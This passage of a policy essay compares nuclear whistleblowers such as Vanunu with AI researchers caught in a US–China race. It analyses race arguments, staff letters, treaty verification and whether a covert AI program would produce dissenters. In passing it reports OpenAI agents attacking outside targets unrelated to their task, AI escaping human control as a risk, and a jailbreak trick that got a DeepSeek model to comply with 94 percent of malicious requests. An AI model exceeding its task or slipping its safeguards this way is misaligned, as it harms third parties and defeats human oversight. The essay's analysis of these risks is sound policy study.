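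Unlike Rotblat, Vanunu doesn't seem to have taken the work to counter an enemy, so his case can't show what people do when a threat they believed in turns out to be false.

### Traitor or whistleblower

The official case against Vanunu begins with the fact that he broke a secrecy agreement he had signed. He did so on a matter that Israel's leaders considered vital to the country's survival, and no voter had authorized him to. He also revealed technical details, such as how the plant separated lithium, that citizens did not need for a debate about whether Israel should have the bomb.

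Many Israelis consider Vanunu a traitor. He later refused to do community service in mostly Jewish West Jerusalem because he feared being attacked, though his fear doesn't show how many people were hostile to him.

His supporters reply that Israelis could not vote on a program their government would not admit existed. They also point out that he went to a newspaper rather than an enemy government. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, called him "the preeminent hero of the nuclear era." Amnesty International's campaign concentrates on the narrower issue of how Israel has treated him, and one can agree with it while thinking that he should have kept quiet.

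Vanunu's supporters have a good defense of his decision to reveal technical details. Israel first said he was a junior employee who knew very little, and he would have had trouble proving otherwise without details that experts could check. An insider who reveals only that a secret program exists is easy to dismiss, but revealing enough to be believed is more likely to do harm.

### Still in Israel

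Vanunu left prison on April 21, 2004, but the government barred him from leaving the country. It cited "a tangible danger" that he would reveal more secrets, according to The Irish Times' *Israel bars Vanunu from leaving for year*. He also needed permission to speak to foreigners and could not go within 500 meters of a border crossing or an airport.

The travel ban was for one year, but officials have kept renewing it. In 2007 a court convicted him of giving interviews to foreign media (JURIST, *Israel nuclear whistleblower convicted of violating terms of release*, 2007), and in 2010 he went back to prison for about three months. The High Court later allowed him very limited contact with foreigners but left nearly all the other restrictions in place, according to +972 Magazine's *High Court*. In 2017 Norway offered to let him live in Oslo with his Norwegian wife, but Israel refused.

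The High Court has rejected Vanunu's petitions to leave Israel, most recently, by Hall's account, in December 2019. The Irish Times' *Nuclear whistleblower Vanunu denied permission to leave Israel* describes a ruling in which the judges said, based on material the state had shown them, that he still had dangerous secrets and wanted to reveal them. Vanunu says he has no secrets left. Ray Kidder, an American nuclear scientist at Livermore, offered to challenge any official who claimed that Vanunu had technical information that was not already public.

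Vanunu last saw the inside of Dimona in 1985, which makes the state's claim hard to believe, although some facts about a building or a production process can stay sensitive for decades. Only the judges and the state have seen the evidence, so outsiders can't check the claim, much as scientists can't check what their government tells them about a rival's secret program.

In July 2024 Vanunu announced on Twitter that the restrictions had been renewed for another year, and his account has since disappeared. Hall wrote in September 2026 that Vanunu still could not leave Israel or speak to foreigners.

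### What the disclosure changed

The Irish Times calls Vanunu's evidence the first concrete proof that Israel could make nuclear bombs. Hall notes that well-informed people in Britain and the United States already knew much of it, so the public probably learned more than their governments did.

Vanunu's disclosure did not change Israel's policy. The government continued to neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons, and the United States did not press it for an answer. Israel has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, so the secret program Vanunu exposed did not violate it. The program Pasechnik exposed did violate a treaty, which gave foreign governments grounds to demand an explanation.

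In May 2026, almost forty years after Vanunu's disclosure, thirty Democratic members of Congress asked the secretary of state for more openness about Israel's nuclear weapons. They gave the American and Israeli war against Iran as a reason, and the war probably influenced them more than his disclosure did.

### Did his punishment deter others?

Kristensen and Korda (2022) write that punishments like Vanunu's have had a "chilling effect" on people who know about Israel's program. They study nuclear arsenals for a living, so they are well placed to notice when insiders won't talk, but this is their judgment and they haven't measured the effect.

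No other Dimona employee is publicly known to have given the press comparable evidence, either in the 28 years between the center's opening and Vanunu's disclosure or in the 40 years since. If such disclosures happened at random, on average once every 28 years, the chance of seeing none in the next 40 years would be about 24 percent, even if his punishment had frightened nobody. His colleagues may also have believed in the nuclear deterrent, and Dimona's managers had good reason to search people for cameras more carefully after 1985.

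Still, the punishment probably had some effect. Pasechnik and Alibek could feel fairly safe once they reached the West, but Vanunu's abduction showed Israelis with secrets that leaving the country might not protect them. The threat of more prison did not silence Vanunu himself, who kept meeting foreigners and giving interviews after his release.

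## How strongly does the race with China hold AI safety researchers?

AI researchers in the United States can resign and criticize their employers without risking anything like Vanunu's punishment, so fear of prison can't explain why anyone who thinks AI could be catastrophic would keep building it. One possible reason is the race frame, a form of the rival-threat argument that describes AI development as a contest that either the United States or China must win. Officials, companies and individual researchers use different versions of it.

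### The government's version

In a 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early case for seeing AI development as a race with China, which he warned "isn't at all out of the game yet." According to *Against racing to AGI*, the essay reportedly influenced people who make American policy. The same year, a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most intellectual work.

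Politicians of both parties talk about AI as a race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing in May 2025 where Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that America "has to beat China in the AI race" and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down."

The argument became military policy in January 2026, in a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, wrote that "speed wins" and referred to "the AI arms race." He told the military to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war," to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment."

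AI researchers call a system aligned if it pursues the goals its designers intend. Hegseth didn't say how much misalignment he would accept, which could mean a chatbot that sometimes ignores instructions or a much more dangerous system that resists human control. He also never named China, only "adversaries" and "the enemy," so no report about Chinese AI could refute his claim.

The administration has since become more cautious. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes two directives from June 2026 that still aim to speed up AI adoption but give the government a larger role in overseeing it. By November the White House had also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

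### Anthropic's version

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is a useful case because it warns that AI could be catastrophic and employs many people who want to prevent that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), justifies building the technology by arguing that many organizations can build powerful AI and that how dangerous it is depends on how they do it. In his view, a careful company can develop safety methods that others copy and put pressure on competitors by attracting the best staff. He concludes that Anthropic's existence lowers the overall risk.

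This is MacAskill's comparison between a worker and a replacement, applied to a company. A company at the front has more influence over the others, but Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field." Whether Anthropic reduces risk depends on which effect is larger. Amodei thinks its record supports the strategy, but nobody can observe what the industry would have done without Anthropic.

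China is a separate part of Amodei's case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or simply put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers." In November he gave three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but he did not promise to stop if China gave up. In that case, Anthropic would still have American competitors and its original argument, so it could continue without contradicting itself.

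Amodei nevertheless wants to slow down. He says that AI has started to speed up the development of its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets unrelated to their task. He proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace of development among democracies, and finally seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments.

A company that fears its rivals may find it hard to slow down alone. *Anthropic研究员辞职，警告AI竞赛正“拿全人类的命下注”* (2026), a Chinese news article from Huxiu, reports that Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if the risks became too high. In February 2026 it narrowed this promise, saying it would delay development only if it was in the lead and the risk of catastrophe was significant. A company that believes it is behind would never have to slow down under such a rule. In November, though, Amodei proposed legal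 speed limits for the whole industry and wrote that Anthropic had taken its first steps toward following them voluntarily.

Critics doubt that safety is Anthropic's real motive. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers object that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first," and that it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the sale raised more than $81 billion. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition.

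The statement doesn't mention China, so it leaves Amodei's claim about authoritarian states unanswered. Its signers probably couldn't have agreed on an answer. They include Nate Soares, who runs an institute that warns of human extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting faster AI development.

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous forum post by CA23 (2026), makes a more detailed criticism. It interprets Anthropic's strategy as racing to build the most capable AI the company thinks it can control, then using its lead to do safety research before going further. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, in which case the plan would fail because of another American company, however far behind China was.

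### The individual's version

The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told The New York Times in 2023 that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done his work. This is the replaceability argument, and it doesn't depend on China. Calling it an excuse suggests that he wasn't fully persuaded by it.

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, combined both arguments in a September 2026 blog post, partly translated in Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes AI models run efficiently on chips, and he expected AI to match him at this within a year. He saw no point in holding back, because other companies' models would "develop all the same" and end his career anyway. He felt he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race."

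Liu was also worried about a rival, writing that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies." He stayed at DeepSeek because it gives its models away, which he hoped would keep a few companies from controlling the technology. Zhang calls the comparison with Hitler abhorrent but thinks Liu probably saw it as a fair reply to Amodei's accusations against China.

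The two halves of Liu's argument are as hard to reconcile as they were at Los Alamos. Amodei says careful people must build AI so that authoritarian governments don't get it first, and Liu's post makes much the same argument about Amodei from the other side.

### How far behind is China?

Much of the public case for an American lead comes from Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that calls for the government to tighten restrictions on China's access to chips. Anthropic estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The gap in computing power is much larger. *2028* cites a projection that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites another study's estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have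 about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

Huawei's output understates what Chinese companies can use, because they also get foreign chips, some through gaps in the export controls. Anthropic has an interest in these numbers too, since the policies it recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors. But Chinese executives also complain of a chip shortage. They have an interest in saying so because they want to buy more chips, but it would be odd for both sides to invent the same shortage.

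If a rival doesn't slow down, a country can't gain more time for itself than the length of its lead without falling behind. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and drop to half speed, while Chinese companies advance at the old American speed. The lead would be gone after a year, and the slowdown would have gained only six months. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic hopes that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be just enough.

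The calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress, but Anthropic's paper says Chinese companies have stayed close partly through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. If American companies improved their models more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. This is a reason to think that an American slowdown would shrink the American lead less than people fear.

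### Does China want to win?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the race between the two countries began as "a fiction," which people in the West promote and use to justify policies that benefit AI companies. On this view, the only real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* takes a middle position and argues that Chinese developers are also racing, but toward other goals, because of limited resources and government policy.

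For *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson interviewed a dozen specialists. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that Xi Jinping mainly sees AI as a way to improve other industries, from manufacturing to science. According to Sheehan, Americans interpret every development as a sign of whether AGI is near, while China's leaders have not started from the assumption that it is. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, calls himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe. He thinks these companies see themselves as fast followers, who let American companies solve the hard problems of safety first.

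The evidence increasingly supports Chorzempa's view. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he was devoted to building AGI. But DeepSeek's ambitions don't show what the Chinese government plans, and it is still unclear whether Chinese leaders think AI will decide which country dominates.

Sheehan also separates two beliefs that people tend to combine when they describe AI as a race. He thinks the United States and China really are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, but he doubts that superintelligence would give China a "decisive strategic advantage." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has expressed the idea of such an advantage by saying that if the United States loses to China on AI, it's all over. Sheehan says nuclear security specialists find it very hard to believe that an AI system could simply disable another country's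 nuclear forces.

### Another missile gap?

*Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, October 2026) argues that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down misjudge China's capabilities. In the original missile gap, forecasters believed in a large Soviet lead that didn't exist.

The comparison with 1960 fits the future of the AI race better than its present. Americans couldn't see most Soviet launch sites then, but anyone can test a Chinese model once its developer releases it, so estimates that China is months behind are more reliable than the old missile counts. Outsiders have much less evidence about unreleased models or about what Chinese leaders would do with a lead. Anthropic reports that Chinese companies have begun keeping their best models to themselves, which may make China's progress harder to judge.

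Groves's confidence in his uranium monopoly led him to underestimate the Soviet atomic bomb program. Someone who feels safe today because China lacks advanced chips could likewise be proved wrong if Chinese engineers find a method that needs fewer chips or learn to make better ones.

A defender of the race argument can add that even a short lead might matter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software flaws without human help. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws. A lead of a few months could also grow if AI does more and more of the work of AI research.

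China might also build dangerous AI without trying to dominate anyone. Anthropic's paper reports that in 2025 only 3 of 13 top Chinese companies published any results of safety tests. American government testers found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when they used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These findings are a good reason to worry about Chinese AI but a weaker reason to race, since building American systems faster wouldn't make Chinese ones safer.

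Bauschard, a critic of Amodei, concedes in *The Race to What?* (2026) that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a slightly better model would turn into military domination, and why Americans should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make armies and factories irrelevant. Public evidence supports the belief that China is a serious competitor not far behind. It gives much less support to the belief that losing a few months to China would mean permanent defeat, which is the belief that would justify taking large risks to stay ahead.

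### What researchers have told interviewers

There seems to be no published survey of whether competition with China affects AI researchers' decisions to stay in their jobs. Surveys do show that many of them are worried about AI. In a 2022 survey described by Fortune (2026), the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Such results can't explain why worried researchers continue.

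Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 who worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. When they discussed whether companies would keep their most capable research models secret, 12 mentioned the wish to preserve a competitive advantage. One participant, a startup founder, described a rivalry between companies, saying that the labs "need to and want to win against each other."

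The researchers invited 182 people, and about six in seven did not take part. Those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. The study was about automation rather than China, so participants who didn't mention China may still have been thinking about it.

### Two staff letters

In the January memorandum, Hegseth had given the military 180 days to require "any lawful use" of AI in its contracts. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk." OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take on the work Anthropic had turned down.

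Employees of those two companies responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided," urging their employers to resist the military's pressure to loosen restrictions. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed by the evening of February 26, some anonymously. The total later approached a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

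The Pentagon could punish Anthropic because it expected to find a replacement. If the other companies had also refused, there would have been no replacement, so the letter's signers were trying to make the replaceability argument false. Their letter is evidence that talk of an arms race doesn't make everyone accept whatever the military wants. But they objected to particular uses of AI, and people who want to beat China could have signed it too.

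The second letter, "Pacing the Frontier," appeared in July 2026 and is the best evidence of how researchers think about the race itself. At first 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed it, and by September more than 1,300 had. The signers wrote that companies and countries were under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development together, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

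In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints an early count by company. The staff numbers come from LinkedIn and are approximate.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Staff (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

More than 90 percent of the staff at each company had not signed, but many of them don't do research, and some may not have heard of the letter before it appeared. Mowshowitz thinks the organizers concentrated on senior people. Signing also took little courage at some companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it.

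Most of the signers who gave their reasons believed the race was real and wanted a way out of it. Leo Gao of OpenAI called it "a deadly race" and wrote that since nobody would stop alone, everyone had to slow down together. His colleague Micah Carroll feared that in an international race "it is likely that no nation will win." Alex Zhao, also of OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

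These researchers see the race as a reason to seek an agreement, as Franck's committee did in 1945. They also see it as a reason to continue their work until there is one, and all of them did. A person can hold this position for years without having to choose between safety and the race.

Few people inside AI companies publicly deny that there is a race. Most of those who reject that description, such as Vagle, work elsewhere. But people who found the race argument unpersuasive had less reason to join an AI company in the first place, so this pattern doesn't show that working at one convinces people.

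### Two people who agreed about the danger

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had joined only months earlier because it took safety more seriously. Coxon wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives." He said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press had told him privately that they were afraid.

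Coxon also tried to explain why they kept building it. According to Huxiu, he thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger, while people at Anthropic had but feared that less careful competitors would take the lead if they stopped. Coxon didn't think a private company should make that decision alone, and he called on the leading American companies to agree on a pace.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with Coxon and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent. Yet he said this while working at Anthropic, whereas Coxon left the AI industry.

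The two men largely agreed about the danger, so their views on it can't fully explain why one stayed and the other left. Hubinger's job was to make AI safer, and he could reasonably think his work mattered more inside the company. Coxon had worked on making models more capable, so leaving was a more direct way to stop adding to the risk. Neither had learned anything new about China, so their cases can't show what researchers would do if the threat turned out to be false. Two people are also too few to show how common either choice is.

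### What Chinese researchers think

The evidence from China is thinner and mostly anecdotal. Zhang describes a Chinese man in the AI field who was baffled when she explained Amodei's reasoning to him at a conference. He could hardly believe that the only reason for restricting China's access to chips was to protect democracy. Comments on Liu's post were overwhelmingly supportive, and some people online called Anthropic "techno-fascist."

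Zhang concludes that the Chinese people in closest contact with American researchers are starting to think that hostility to China is those researchers' only motive. State media encourage this view. After Amodei's September essay, the Global Times called his proposal to slow down a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). If researchers like Liu agree, American talk of a race may be giving Chinese researchers a reason to race, and it makes American proposals for a joint slowdown harder to trust.

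Anthropic's paper reports that more researchers in Chinese companies have become concerned about safety, although their employers' practices lag behind. It is hard to tell how many would support a slowdown. In his post, Liu broke off a passage on how AI might bring about communism because he worried it wouldn't get past the censors.

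## Would the same argument silence safety researchers in a covert AI program?

The AI researchers who signed the July 2026 letter were discussing work that everyone knew about and no treaty prohibited. Suppose instead that the United States and China have agreed to limit the training of advanced AI, and that one of them secretly continues. Its officials tell the staff that the other country is cheating too. No such program has come to light, so we can only infer how its researchers would respond from the record of the weapons programs, allowing for the ways a covert AI program would differ.

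### A danger to the people who build it

Unlike an atomic bomb, which endangers the people it falls on, an AI that escaped human control could kill its makers along with everyone else. A researcher can therefore fear the rival program as much as her colleagues do and still think that building the AI is worse than not building it.

The bomb's physicists briefly faced a similar question when some of them wondered whether the first test might ignite the atmosphere. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Arthur Compton's answer from a 1959 magazine article: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Calculations convinced the physicists that the air would not burn, so they never had to make that choice. But nobody can yet calculate whether people could control an AI much more capable than themselves.

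Scientists don't always dissent when their work endangers them, though. By Alibek's account, no one defected from Biopreparat until ten years after the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979. But that outbreak was local, and officials had hidden its cause.

The risk of losing control can change which choice is better in the first case of the earlier worked example. In that case, the rival had a 90 percent chance of building if the country built and a 60 percent chance if it abstained. Building scored −37 and abstaining scored −60. Now suppose that every program, the country's own and the rival's, has the same chance *c* of a catastrophe that scores −100. If the country builds, its own program certainly runs and the rival's has a 90 percent chance of running, which lowers the expected score by 100*c* + 90*c*, to −37 − 190*c*. If it abstains, only the rival's program can run, which lowers the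 expected score by 60*c*, to −60 − 60*c*. Building is therefore the worse choice once *c* exceeds about 0.18.

These numbers are invented to illustrate how two researchers can agree completely about the rival and still disagree about the work. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent scores building at −46.5 and abstaining at −63, and so prefers to build. Another who puts it at 30 percent scores building at −94 and abstaining at −78, and so prefers to abstain.

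The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad as a rival's monopoly, building would be the worse choice above about 1.8 percent. The sum also counts two catastrophes as twice as bad as one. If a catastrophe can happen only once, and its score of −100 replaces the score of whatever else would have happened, the threshold is about 22 percent.

Fear of losing control weakens the rival-threat argument, but officials could still persuade the researcher who puts the risk at 30 percent. If they convinced her that the rival would build regardless of what her country did, abstaining would score −130 and building −100.

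*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that a shared catastrophe need not slow a race. The harm falls on every player alike, so it cancels out when each decides whether to move first. Even a poor chance of controlling the AI is better than the loser's chance, which is zero. The argument holds if the danger is the same whoever wins. In the worked example the harm doesn't cancel out, because the country's program adds a second chance of disaster and makes the rival's program more likely. The disagreement is over whether a program adds to the danger or only replaces the rival's, which is the replaceability argument applied to countries.

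Governments and their employees may also rank the outcomes differently. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States that is 90 percent sure it could control a superintelligence and sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. A state that cares most about its own survival would consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, so it would accept a 10 percent risk of losing control to avoid a 20 percent risk of domination. A researcher might agree with both figures and still refuse to help, because she and her family could survive Chinese domination but not extinction.

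### "Better us than them"

Officials could answer that the rival is less careful, so the world is safer if their own country builds the AI first. This argument is aimed at the people who worry most, since someone who mainly enjoys the research doesn't need persuading. Unlike a physicist who designs a better bomb, a safety researcher can believe that her work makes the product less dangerous. She can then conclude that she is needed more in a dangerous program than in a safe one.

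"If we don't, they will" is a weaker argument than it sounds, because a more reckless rival can make building slightly worse than abstaining. Suppose the country's own program has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If the rival's program is equally risky, building scores −56 and abstaining −66. If the rival's chance of catastrophe is 50 percent, building scores −92 and abstaining −90. Abstaining comes out ahead in the second case because building makes the rival more likely to build too in this example.

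"Better us than them" therefore holds only if the country's program would stop the rival's or make it safer. Amodei says that a careful company can develop safety methods for others to copy. A covert program could hardly share its methods with the rival without revealing itself. It could still try to finish first and then prevent the rival from finishing, but a safety researcher could reasonably ask how, and whether the rival would go to war over it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would take time and money away from safety research and make it harder for the two countries to collaborate on it.

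### What a treaty would change

Scientists at Los Alamos broke no agreement, and Biopreparat's scientists say nobody told them about the treaty they were breaking. AI researchers would almost certainly know about a treaty that banned their work. Anyone who objected could point to a rule their government had publicly accepted, instead of having to persuade colleagues from first principles.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would go further by protecting people who report actual or planned violations in good faith, canceling any secrecy contract that would stop them from reporting, and requiring member countries to offer them and their families asylum. But a government that secretly broke the main rule would probably break the rule on whistleblowers too, so asylum in other countries is the most important protection.

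Scher suggests that leaders should publicly declare that working on a covert project is a serious offense, even when a superior orders it. As a precedent, he cites a 1973 directive in which CIA director James Schlesinger told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A public declaration would make it harder for scientists to treat the program as somebody else's decision. Scher guesses informally that outlawing frontier research would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. We can't infer from this guess how many people would agree if their own government asked them in secret and promised not to prosecute.

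Once safety researchers had agreed to take part, the law might help keep them quiet, since reporting the program would mean admitting their own role. Even so, in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, between 20 and 33 percent of the whistleblowers were complicit in the wrongdoing they reported.

A treaty could also produce evidence about the rival. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is an assurance game, in which each country would build it only out of fear of the other. If they are right, even imperfect inspections could remove the reason for the program. The draft agreement would give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it. But its executive council would have to make that decision by consensus, so a single member could block the inspection.

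Inspectors could not find every AI chip. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced can be identified. Many of the rest can probably be traced too, which leaves something like a million that could be in a hidden facility.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed an agreement between the United States and China that it calls Plan A. *Additional research for Plan A* gives the group's estimate that if China started diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence of cheating. The group's staff had different intuitions about this and remain very uncertain.

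Whether a hidden program that small would justify a secret response depends on the treaty. Under Plan A, supervised AI development continues in the open, and *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports the claim that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with it. A researcher who is told "they are cheating too" could then reply that the cheaters would fall behind anyway. If the treaty required everyone to stop AI development, even a slow hidden project might eventually get ahead, and her government would have a better case for responding in secret.

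### Who would be inside

Many AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, and the best of them can find work almost anywhere. That should make it easier to leave a covert program, as it was for Rotblat, who had a laboratory in Liverpool to return to. Many have also said publicly that AI might be catastrophic, and may find it embarrassing to tell themselves later that they never thought about the danger.

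A government staffing a secret program could use the same facts to keep out people who are likely to object. Officials listed the signers of Szilard's petition only after it was signed, but a security officer today could start with the 1,300 names on the July letter. Foreign citizens would face particular suspicion, as Rotblat did. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which proposes a secure national program after interviews with more than 100 specialists, includes a chapter on personnel security. Such screening is meant to stop spies, but it could also exclude likely objectors. Most of those who remained would already believe in the race, so they would need little convincing.

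Screening would exclude some skilled people, who are already scarce. The draft agreement puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. It quotes David Luan, then the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, as saying he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget. A government that rejected everyone with doubts might be unable to build what it wanted.

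Automation could reduce the number of people a secret program needs, and this may be the most important difference from the weapons programs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-4 and 1,254 whom Google credited for Gemini. AI now writes much of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research, and Scher thinks it may do all of it by the time a treaty takes effect. A secret program might then need only a small group of trusted people who understood its purpose. Others would still have to build and maintain the data centers, but like most of the workers at Oak Ridge, they might not know what the work was for.

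*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also raises the possibility of training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse prohibited work and report it. A government could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know what they had done and could report it.

Secrecy around AI is already increasing in the United States. The White House finished a framework for testing advanced models by its August 2026 deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, as Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). It still had not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). AI companies were also working with the White House on secret safety measures, as Tucker reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026).

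There are respectable reasons for some of this secrecy. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told Congress in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. None of the secrecy is evidence of a covert program. But researchers used to keeping legitimate secrets would notice less of a change if they were later asked to keep an illegitimate one.

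AI may also help governments watch their own staff. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, suggests that security services could use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will meet their sources. It also predicts that AI will make disinformation widespread, which would make human sources more important. An insider's report would then be more valuable to other governments and more dangerous to deliver.

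### Who would leave, protest or tell

The differences affect each form of dissent separately, because leaving, protesting and telling outsiders require different things.

Most refusals and resignations would come at the beginning. Some researchers would refuse to join, as Max Born and Lise Meitner refused to work on the bomb, and others would resign when their project became secret. Those who doubt that anyone can control the AI would probably be the most likely to refuse or resign. Judging by Los Alamos, which almost nobody left after Germany surrendered, few would resign later, even if the news about the rival changed. Officials could order those who did leave to keep quiet, as Captain de Silva ordered Rotblat. Under the draft agreement, countries would monitor where researchers in restricted fields were working, so a group of well-known researchers who disappeared from public view might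 still attract attention.

This prediction would be wrong if an exposed program's records showed that many willing recruits resigned after months of work, especially soon after learning that the rival was keeping its promises.

Among people who joined, internal protest would probably be the most common form of dissent. Most protesters would probably ask for more tests, a slower pace or contact with the rival, and few would ask the government to end the program. The Franck Report and Szilard's petition concerned the use of the bomb, not its existence, and the July letter asked for tools to slow AI development without calling for a slowdown yet. Protest would probably start among the people who test the AI for dangerous behavior. They would see the worst results, and like the Met Lab's scientists in 1945, they might have more time to think than colleagues with deadlines.

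Half of the whistleblowers in the sample of thirty first reported the problem inside their organization, and at least 83 percent eventually told someone outside. In a covert program, many people might report a problem only internally. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which considers what would happen if the American government took over AGI development, proposes formal channels for dissent, procedures for pausing the work, and required reports both at regular intervals and whenever the project passed certain levels of computing power. The channels for dissent would do more good if they led to someone who did not depend on the program's success. The Chicago protests went through Compton, who disagreed with them, and a covert program would have even fewer outsiders allowed to read a complaint.

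This prediction would also be wrong if the protesters mostly demanded that the program stop, or if nobody who privately thought the program might kill everyone protested.

Disclosure would be rare. Biopreparat had perhaps 250 employees who officially knew its purpose, and two senior scientists defected in about eighteen years, or one for every 2,250 person-years of work. At that rate, a covert AI program with 150 people who knew its purpose would have about a 12 percent chance of producing a defector within two years, and one with 1,000 would have about a 59 percent chance. A rate based on two defectors is very rough, and one of them left while the Soviet state was weakening and the other after it had broken up. AI researchers might also speak sooner because their own lives would be at stake. Still, Alibek took sixteen years to leave and an AI program might finish in two, so a small team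 that works quickly would be hard to catch through defectors.

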